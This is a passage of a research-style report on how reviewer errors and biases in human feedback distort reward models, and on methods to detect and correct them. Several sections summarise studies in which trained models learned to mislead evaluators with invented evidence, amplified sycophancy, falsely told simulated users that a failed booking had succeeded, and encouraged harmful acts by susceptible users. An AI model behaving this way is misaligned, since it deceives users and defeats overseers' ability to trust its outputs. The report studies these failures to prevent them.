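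A company with detailed records could test the paper's predictions. Annotators who have spent longer with distressing material should increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Models trained on their labels should show this style most clearly in conversations about distress and hardly at all in neutral ones. The proposed audit checks whether labels vary with time on the task and the recent share of sensitive prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines. Without those controls, an auditor could mistake annotators' correct use of a new rule for a shared emotional change. If the labels stay stable under these controls, the hypothesis loses support.

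Rater-state bias remains a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is no direct evidence that strain has altered the preference labels used to train any particular model.

### Disagreement that isn't noise

Kraus and Kroll's case for preserving disagreement applies here too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes earlier research which found that annotators' beliefs and identities affected what they labelled as toxic, and that models that preserved individual annotators' views could outperform models trained on the majority label. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that stable disagreement can reflect values, and that training methods should then represent more than one view. They also see some use in unstable answers, because someone who prefers one answer in three out of four contexts may have a weak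 but real preference.

Comparing annotators' labels with their own earlier labels, as well as with each other's, helps to separate differences in values from noise. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, 138 uses of "rather than" annoyed at least one of the two annotators, but only 19 annoyed both. Each annotator agreed with their own earlier "annoying" labels far more often than with the other's. Most of their disagreement was therefore about taste, and repeating the items more often wouldn't have removed it.

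Annotators who judge consistently may still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could repeat their own verdicts perfectly while disagreeing with each other, so repeated items can't reveal the misunderstanding. A developer has to ask annotators how they interpret the word, or analyse which kinds of answer each group approves. If their interpretations differ, clearer instructions may resolve the disagreement. If they interpret the question the same way and still disagree, the developer has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

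## What training does with mistaken approvals

Some verdicts will be wrong, whatever standard the developer chooses. Training can still produce a good model, because a reward model learns from thousands of verdicts at once and many mistakes average out. Mistakes don't average out when reviewers make them more often about some kinds of output than others.

### Evenly spread mistakes

Suppose a reward model can pick out a certain kind of output, such as short contract summaries, but can't tell which individual summaries contain an error. Let q be the share of these outputs that are good. Reviewers approve a share 1 − F of the good ones and a share 1 − H of the defective ones, so the expected approval rate is

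a = q(1 − F) + (1 − q)(1 − H) = (1 − H) + q(H − F).

This is a straight line from 1 − H, where every output is defective, to 1 − F, where every output is good. Mistakes flatten the line, but if H is greater than F and both are the same for all kinds of output, the kind with a larger share of good outputs always has the higher approval rate.

Reviewers 1 and 2 from the earlier example are equally skilled, but reviewer 2 is more lenient. Their approval rates for two kinds of output would be as follows.

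| | 60% of outputs good | 90% of outputs good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Reviewer 1 (H = 84%, F = 16%) | 57% | 77% | 20 points |
| Reviewer 2 (H = 50%, F = 2.3%) | 79% | 93% | 14 points |

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable automatic checkers, derives the same line and shows how it affects training. In the common method it studies, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The average advantage of a good answer over a defective one is then (H − F)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If H − F is positive, training moves the model toward good answers, though more slowly when the difference is small. If it is zero, the model learns nothing about quality from the verdicts. If it is negative, training makes defects more common.

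*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how random mistakes affect training by corrupting the verdicts of a checker that ran unit tests. When the checker passed 5% of wrong answers and failed 5% of right ones, the model's best test score was 0.892. The best score was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.851 when both were 40%. At 50%, where the verdicts were no better than chance, it was 0.781, which presumably reflects the model's existing ability and the choice of the best point in each run. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little, but they support the idea that a model can tolerate many mistakes if the mistakes are random.

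### The cost in labels

A flatter line makes differences in quality harder to see through chance variation. With n verdicts, the approval rate has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). To turn an approval rate into an estimate of q, we divide by H − F, which also divides the standard error. The number of labels needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to

a(1 − a)/(H − F)².

When half the outputs are defective, this is 0.50 × 0.50/0.68², or 0.54, for reviewer 1 and 0.74 × 0.26/0.477², or about 0.85, for reviewer 2. Reviewer 2, the lenient one, therefore has to supply about 1.6 times as many labels as reviewer 1 for the same precision. To estimate q with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a developer needs 100 labels from a perfect reviewer, about 216 from reviewer 1 and about 340 from reviewer 2.

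The comparison reverses when only 5% of outputs are defective. Reviewer 2 then needs about 60% as many labels as reviewer 1, because reviewer 1's frequent rejections of good outputs add more noise than reviewer 2's missed defects. Leniency therefore doesn't always increase the number of labels needed, and when it applies equally to every output, the developer can make up for it by collecting more labels.

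### When a feature earns the reward

More verdicts don't help if H or F depends on a feature of the output. Suppose reviewers judge cautious answers as reviewer 1 does and confident answers as reviewer 2 does. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers flagged the fewest factual errors in assertive text, which suggests that a difference in this direction is realistic. Suppose also that the cautious answer is of a kind that is good 80% of the time, and the confident answer is of a kind that is good 60% of the time.

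| | Cautious answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good | 80% | 60% |
| Expected approval | 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.68 = 70% | 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.477 = 79% |
| Score the reward model learns | 0.87 | 1.30 |

The reward model learns to rank the worse answer higher, and more data would only strengthen that ranking. Even if cautious answers were always right, reviewers would approve only 84% of them, and confident answers that were right about 72% of the time would be approved more often. Length can have the same effect. If reviewers skim long reports and miss more of their defects, padding a defective report makes approval more likely.

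*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that error rates can vary from item to item in a broad range of ways without changing the ranking. For example, reviewers might make more mistakes on borderline outputs than on clear ones and still approve better outputs more often. But errors that favour a feature other than quality can change the ranking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a model is trained on a biased reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose the model in our example starts out writing cautious and confident answers equally often. With a β of 5, the share of confident answers rises to 90%. The expected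 approval rate rises from 75% to 78%, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model had improved, but the share of good answers falls from 70% to 62%.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others.

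The same selection method made the model more truthful elsewhere, so the increase came from the reward. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the researchers instructed a model to agree or disagree, and answers it gave without that instruction might score differently. They also used rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, but such comparisons don't remove a preference for answers that agree with the user.

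Criterion drift does similar damage when developers collect verdicts on different kinds of output at different times. Suppose reviewers judge an old version of a model in January, using reviewer 1's criterion, and a new version in March, when they have become as lenient as reviewer 2. If 80% of the old version's outputs are good and 60% of the new version's are, reviewers again approve 70% of the old version's outputs and 79% of the new version's. The reward model can then learn to favour the distinctive features of the new version's style. If the reviewers had judged an equal mix of both versions in each month, they would have approved 79% of the old version's outputs and 68% of the new version's.

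### Training that raised mistaken approvals

These examples hold H and F fixed while the model learns, but training can change them by teaching the model to produce defects that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

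Two reward models scored the answers to the questions. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on general comparisons of chatbots. Programs received a reward of 1 if they passed the two easiest tests, a rule chosen because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed.

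| Task and reward | Mistaken approvals, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rates of mistaken approval cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The evaluators put in about as much effort after training as before, so carelessness is not a good explanation. In the first row, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. If half of the answers they judged were correct, H − F was about −0.17, and training on their verdicts would have made correct answers rarer.

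The outputs had also changed. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some of them passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

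They repeated the training for one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the missing information can't fully explain the original result.

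In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the setup as realistic because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long source. That is true of many reviewers, but it doesn't justify hiding the source from the model in training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't repeat the human study, so the evaluators' mistakes are still evidence that a trained model's outputs can raise the rate of mistaken approval. Neither study shows how often this happens when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

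### Thumbs up and the sycophancy rollback

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on users' feedback can reward misleading answers, and point out that this has happened in a product. The clearest case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

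This can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the flattering answer trails by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, and training starts to favour flattery.

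OpenAI's live tests before release also use thumbs ratings as a measure of success, so an answer that received undeserved approval in training could receive it again in testing. No pre-release evaluation specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and saw by that Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

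In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help more with flattery that users come to regret than with flattery they keep enjoying.

### When users can't see the result

Some mistaken approvals come from users who judge sensibly but lack the facts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with KTO on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one scenario, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

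H can also depend on who the user is. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made a minority of users easy to influence and had them approve when the model encouraged them to do harmful things. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while treating the others properly. This would barely show in an average approval rate. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers designed the users' reactions.

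Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed a small language model that shopped for simulated users and learned every night from the day's work. A separate model used the users' reactions to select which attempts the shopping model should learn from. The shopping model started with a score of about 13 out of 100, and runs that learned from the true outcomes reached about 62 within a week.

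One version of the reader scored polite farewells as approval. When a shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", the reader gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs with this reader fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night and never recovered. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed fairly close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 points by day 60. They had trained on few failures, but also on only about two attempts a day.

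Across 97 runs, those that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with 3 points or fewer. A run had at most six lessons on its first night, too few for a mistake to average out.

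Kongsilp also tested customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order correctly. The reader interpreted their thanks accurately, but about 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed.

The error rates also differed by task. In conversations recorded before any learning, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. If we count everything else as a rejection, H − F was 0.44 for retail and −0.24 for airlines. Some airline tasks required the model to refuse a request, which may explain why customers seldom approved of correct work.

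After 30 days of learning from these reactions, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of all test tasks, down from 23%. Mistaken approvals can't be the only reason, because runs that learned from true outcomes also fell, to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the runs that learned from reactions ended at 2% and those that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%. The models were small and the customers simulated, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial systems, but no method can recover from a user's reaction a fact the user didn't know.

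### Estimating the error rate of each output

If a developer knew H and F for every output, they could use the approval formula to calculate the share of good outputs, but they usually can't learn these rates from the verdicts alone. Reviewers would approve 70% of outputs if about 79% were good and they judged as reviewer 1 does, or if about 42% were good and they judged as reviewer 2 does. Collecting more verdicts would give a more precise approval rate but wouldn't show which case is true.

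In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues therefore add a small set of clean labels, which could come from careful expert checks, repeated annotation or test items with known answers. A small network estimates H and F for each output. The method then uses those estimates to work backwards through the approval formula, from each noisy verdict to an estimate of the true label.

It then compares the outputs and their estimated labels with the clean set using optimal transport, which measures how much change it takes to turn one collection into another. The total is larger when matched items differ more in their texts or labels. The network adjusts its estimated labels to reduce this total, so similar outputs should end up with similar labels.

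The last step is a corrected loss. Let L_A be the ordinary loss if the label is "approve" and L_R the loss if it is "reject". The reward model trains on

- (H·L_A − F·L_R)/(H − F) after an approval,
- [(1 − F)·L_R − (1 − H)·L_A]/(H − F) after a rejection.

For reviewer 2, these come to about 1.05L_A − 0.05L_R and 2.05L_R − 1.05L_A. A rejection from such a lenient reviewer is strong evidence, so it counts for much more than an approval. If the guessed rates are right, the corrected loss on average equals the loss from perfect labels. But if H and F are nearly equal, the division magnifies every error in the guesses.

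Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value means predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all outputs | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
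| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating the rates separately for each output made a large difference, which supports the distinction between uniform and feature-dependent mistakes. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was smaller, and several other methods had a lower average absolute error. CleanRM also helped in later training. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 on a safety test after training with CleanRM, compared with 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with the ordinary reward model.

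The researchers introduced the errors artificially and set the error rate for each output using another reward model's predictions. This test favours CleanRM, because it can learn error rates that depend on the text. Errors that depend on the time of day or the reviewer would be harder for it to model, unless the developer also supplied that information. The method also assumes that the clean labels are correct. If the experts who provide them are themselves too easily impressed by confident answers, CleanRM will learn their bias.

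### Tracing bias to individual labels

Another approach looks for the particular labels that push a reward model in the wrong direction. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model's errors on a trusted set of examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. The estimate is

influence of label i = −vᵀM⁻¹g_i.

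Here g_i is the slope of the loss for that label, v is the slope of the loss on the trusted set, and M describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted examples. Calculating the exact value is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximate M⁻¹ and compress each slope from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

They tested the method on 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. In one version of the data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted sets contained 2,629 examples in which the better answer was concise and 171 in which it was helpful without being sycophantic. Influence scores were better for finding the flipped labels than several outlier detectors were, and better than asking GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro directly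 which answer was more helpful.

The small trusted set for sycophancy is encouraging, but the researchers built it to expose a bias they had planted. A developer has to suspect a bias before assembling examples that reveal it, whereas CleanRM can use a general sample of clean labels. An advantage of influence scores is that they identify specific verdicts to check. Someone does need to check them, because a correct label on an unusual output may also conflict with the trusted examples. The method has not yet been shown to work on single approve-or-reject verdicts, or on a bias that most reviewers share.

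## Changing how the verdict is asked for

CleanRM and influence scores work on labels that reviewers have already given. A developer can also change the question, the order of the outputs or the number of reviewers before collecting labels. Most of these changes address only one distortion.

### Choosing between two outputs

Comparing a good output with a defective one removes the approval threshold, because the reviewer only has to pick the more suspicious of the two. If x_D and x_G are the levels of suspicion, the reviewer is right whenever x_D − x_G is above 0. This difference averages d′. Each level has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the chance of a correct choice is

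Φ(d′/√2).

When half the outputs are defective, the highest possible accuracy for single verdicts is Φ(d′/2), and only a reviewer with a c of 0 reaches it. At a d′ of 1, that maximum is 69%, compared with 76% for pairs. A lenient reviewer with a c of 1 would get only 62% of single verdicts right but still 76% of pairs.

Real comparisons often fall short of this prediction. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments and ran one of their own, which compared choices between two successive displays with two yes-or-no verdicts with the same timing. They found little evidence that the choices were unbiased, and their own data contradicted the predicted √2 advantage.

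People choosing between two options favour one position. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) calls such order effects "strong and prevalent" and suggests that undecided people guess, favouring one option. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1 needs 0.5 more suspicion, on the same scale, to blame the first output than the second, they are right 64% of the time when the defect comes first and 86% when it comes second. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but a model whose answers always came first would look better than it is. Randomizing the positions prevents this.

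People's choices can depend on their earlier ones even when their average bias is near zero. In one set of data from *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, the bias measure c was 0.03 overall, yet people tended to repeat a choice that had been correct and to avoid one that had been wrong.

The order in which people see two AI outputs seems to have little effect on which one they prefer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Separate helpfulness scores also favored the second responses, so those responses may have been better. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people were over 90% consistent.

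A more serious limit is that the winner of a pair may still be unacceptable. When both answers in *PARIKSHA* contained invented information, people still picked a winner 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators the option "Neither response is valid" and excluded the judgements that chose it from the data. This avoids rewarding the better of two bad answers, but it brings back an approval threshold, because annotators must decide when an answer is too bad to accept.

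Comparisons also don't remove a reviewer's bias toward a particular feature. If a confident tone lowers suspicion by one standard deviation, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who compares a confident defective answer with a cautious good one will be right 76% of the time instead of 92%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparisons can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style, though its evidence comes from AI evaluators.

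The best direct comparison of the two formats with human judges is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from scores (0.697), where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the numbers.

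Comparisons alone gave a ranking with no fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues anchored the ranking with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. A developer could similarly have reviewers compare each output with a reference that experts consider barely acceptable. Reviewers would then all use the same threshold, but their verdicts would be less precise. If the reference lies midway between the good and defective curves and a reviewer's impression of it is as noisy as their impression of the output, accuracy at a d′ of 1 falls from 69% to 64%.

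### Pointing to the worst part first

People tend to miss rare targets when searching, but giving them a different kind of choice helps. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with 125 adults in total, in which people picked the item that looked most like the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. The tendency to miss rare targets, called the low-prevalence effect, was strong under the usual instructions but was not detectable with this method.

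People now select something in every display, so an airport that worked this way would flag every bag, as Becker and colleagues point out. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* therefore added a second step. After clicking on the most T-like shape, people said whether it was really a T. They were again less likely to say yes to a real T when real Ts were rare. Similarly, people watching road videos located the hazards regardless of how common they were, but were less willing to say that a rare hazard required a response.

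For AI outputs, the equivalent would be to ask reviewers which sentence or line of code is most likely to be wrong before asking for a verdict. The search results suggest that this would help reviewers who stop reading too early but not those who find the faulty line and let it pass. It would also record which passage the reviewer found most suspicious, so a second person could judge that passage without reading the whole output.

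### Asking how sure the reviewer is

A graded answer keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. In the following example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 chooses among four answers, separated by cutoffs at 0, 1 and 2 on the evidence scale.

| Answer | Share of good outputs | Share of defective outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Surely good | 50% | 2% |
| Probably good | 34% | 14% |
| Probably defective | 14% | 34% |
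| Surely defective | 2% | 50% |

If the developer rejects only the outputs marked "surely defective", H is 50% and F is 2%, as for reviewer 2 in the earlier examples. If the developer also rejects those marked "probably defective", H is 84% and F is 16%, as for reviewer 1. Rejecting everything except "surely good" raises H to 98% and F to 50%. One set of answers gives three points on the ROC curve, so the developer can choose the cutoff after the reviewers have answered.

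We can also use the points to check the assumption that the good and defective curves are equally wide. On the z scale, this reviewer's points lie on a line with a slope of 1, as they should if the widths are equal. If the defective curve were 1.5 times as wide as the good one, the slope would be about 0.67.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) tested whether skill measured in this way depends on the form of the question. The same people detected faint patterns by answering yes or no, by answering yes, no or "not sure", and by choosing between two displays. The estimates agreed closely once the analysis accounted for how much evidence each person needed before saying yes. About 25 trials gave a reasonable estimate with the yes-or-no task. The two-display task needed more, partly because people who see nothing still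 guess right half the time. But a developer would need far more than 25 outputs, because the experimenters could adjust the strength of each pattern based on the person's earlier answers.

Reviewers use rating scales differently, so one person's "surely defective" may be another's "probably defective". Zhao and colleagues point out that averaging people's scores mixes these differences with differences in quality. A developer should draw a separate ROC curve for each reviewer, which takes many more items with known answers than pooling everyone's ratings does.

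Asking for a verdict and a rating in the same session may also be unwise. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* reports that when people reproduced what they had seen, mixing in a yes-or-no detection task introduced decision biases into their reproductions. If the same happens with AI outputs, a reviewer's leniency could influence a rating that was meant to avoid it.

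The benefit for training is uncertain. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how much better the preferred response was, and gave strong preferences more weight in the loss. Their reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7, but another way of using the same ratings left it at 91.5. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" and gained 0.6 points on a newer version of the test, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Both results come from comparisons between two responses, so they are only indirect evidence about graded approval of a single response.

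### Response time

Developers can record how long a choice takes without asking anything more of the reviewer. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries and triggers a choice. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If the difference in reward between two outputs is r and the boundaries are at 1 and −1, the probability of choosing the better output and the average decision time are

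P = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) and T = tanh(r)/r.

When r rises from 2 to 4, P rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, and measuring that difference well would take thousands of choices. The average time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response time is therefore most informative when the choices are nearly unanimous. Sawarni and colleagues found large gains in learning efficiency, including on pairs of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times with this model.

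Response time could also show how strongly different people feel. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer answer A (r = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer answer B (r = −2). Together, these users would choose A about 52% of the time, although the average preference is 0.25 in favour of B. The B supporters would decide about twice as fast, which would reveal their stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of people's choices between rewards received at different times. It assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, which is doubtful when some reviewers read carefully and others skim.

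In the one test on real judgements of AI text, response time was not a useful sign of preference strength, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions while being timed. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the test on MultiPref, a data set with four annotations per pair, and ranked each annotator's choices by speed to allow for differences between people. In simulations, their method had needed only 61–83% as much data as ordinary training.

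A quick approval may come from a reviewer who is certain that the output is good or from one who hasn't read it. The students who accepted every AI suggestion, for instance, were much faster than the others. A developer who took speed as a sign of certainty would give careless approvals the most weight.

### Stakes, warnings and pace

Telling reviewers how bad each error is should shift their criterion for rejecting an output. With a d′ of 2 and 5% of outputs defective, the best criterion for a reviewer who considers both errors equally bad catches only 32% of defects. If the instructions say that a mistaken approval is ten times as bad as a mistaken rejection, the optimal β falls from 19 to 1.9 and the optimal c from 1.47 to 0.32. A reviewer using the new criterion catches 75% of defects, but rejects about 89 good outputs per 1,000 reviewed instead of 6.

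Like the payment experiment described earlier, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduced the low-prevalence effect in search tasks. Warnings alone are less effective. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that the effect persisted in an earlier study that explicitly warned participants about it. Since people often adjust too little even to real payoffs, a developer should check whether new instructions changed H and F.

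Payoffs and instructions can improve a reviewer's ability to recognize defects only by making the reviewer look harder. A clearer standard can sometimes improve it by drawing attention to evidence that reviewers had overlooked, such as the absence of deadlines in a contract. But the standard may leave out qualities that are hard to put into words.

Forcing people to slow down has a poor record in the search experiments that Becker and colleagues reviewed. The low-prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when each display was split into two halves shown one after the other. Video recording made people better at finding targets overall but didn't reduce the effect. These results make it less likely that the students who had to give reasons for their decisions improved only because they took longer, though a letter search is very different from judging a research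 proposal.

The value of breaks and session limits depends on how much of the problem is fatigue. The Swedish nurses' ratings showed no sign of fatigue just before breaks. Even if a session limit had kept Anthropic's testers performing as they did early on, about 83% would still have approved the dangerous command. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to sessions of different lengths and give them the same defective and good outputs at the end. Breaks cost little, so a developer may reasonably offer them without waiting for the results, but they are not a substitute for checking accuracy.

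### Random order and hidden verdicts

Giving each reviewer a different random order keeps earlier items from pushing everyone's verdict on the same output in the same direction, though those items still influence individual verdicts. For the alternating reviewers in the earlier example, averaging over many random orders would remove most of the distortion from each output's label. Shuffling also removes context, so an AI agent's actions should stay in sequence within a task, but the tasks can appear in random order.

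Hiding earlier verdicts prevents a different kind of shared error. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms with computer prompts that marked suspicious areas. Correct prompts reduced misses, but incorrect ones increased both misses and false alarms. A colleague's verdict may influence people more or less than a computer prompt does, but the trade-off is similar. Showing the verdict helps when the colleague is right but makes it harder for the second reviewer to catch the colleague's mistakes.

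### A second reviewer

Suppose two people with reviewer 1's rates (H = 84%, F = 16%) check each output separately, and either can reject it. If their errors are independent, both approve a defective output 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of the time, so H rises to 97%. But both approve a good output only 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of the time, so F rises to 29%.

Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a smoothly written false claim can fool both. If their verdicts on defective outputs have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss a defect is 0.16² + ρ × 0.16 × 0.84. The same correction applies to good outputs. The table assumes that 5% of 1,000 outputs are defective.

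| | H | F | Defects approved | Good outputs rejected | H of a single, stricter reviewer with the same F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 84% | 16% | 8 | 152 | 84% |
| Two, independent errors | 97% | 29% | 1 | 280 | 93% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 91% | 23% | 5 | 216 | 89% |
| Two, correlation of 1 | 84% | 16% | 8 | 152 | 84% |

The last column shows how much of the improvement comes from adding a second reviewer. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the pair's d′ is about 2.5, compared with 2 for each reviewer alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 2.1, so the developer could get nearly the same result by asking one reviewer to be stricter. Requiring both reviewers to reject would move the line the other way, lowering both H and F.

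Graded answers would make better use of the second reviewer. If the developer could average the two reviewers' levels of suspicion and their errors were independent, d′ would rise to about 2.8 (2√2). Two yes-or-no verdicts lose part of that gain because they treat a reviewer who narrowly approves the same as one who sees nothing wrong.

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double review, where two people search, reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. They warn that the cost may be prohibitive. Kaufmann and colleagues had more success using several annotators to compare AI text. When their reward model treated agreement among four annotators as a sign of a strong preference, its score rose by 3 points, and it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Each pair needed four annotations, however, so the reduction mainly helps developers who already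 collect several per pair.

High agreement after filtering is weaker evidence of reliability. Wang and colleagues collected judgements from three to five annotators per task, and agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They kept the three most similar judgements for each task and dropped tasks on which even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the tasks with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. Some of the discarded judgements were probably careless, but this procedure would raise agreement even if every annotator had been equally careful. It can also discard the judgement of the one person who noticed a defect that the others missed.

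## Test items with known answers and statistical correction

Better questions and second reviewers may reduce mistaken approvals, but they don't show how many remain. To find out, a developer can measure a reviewer's H and F by mixing in probe items, which are outputs that experts have already found to be good or defective. Probes can also change how the reviewer judges, for instance by making defects seem more common. The measured H and F then reflect the reviewer's behavior while probes are in use, and H may fall again once they stop.

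### Probes that steer

In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. One block had 250 displays, 10% of them with a T, and no feedback. Another had 250 similar displays plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For some students, the extra displays came together in the middle of the block, and half contained a T. For the others, they were scattered through the block, and all contained a T. After the student answered an extra display, a red circle marked the T if there was one. Students found more of the Ts in the 250 regular displays when the block included extra ones, and the two versions helped about equally.

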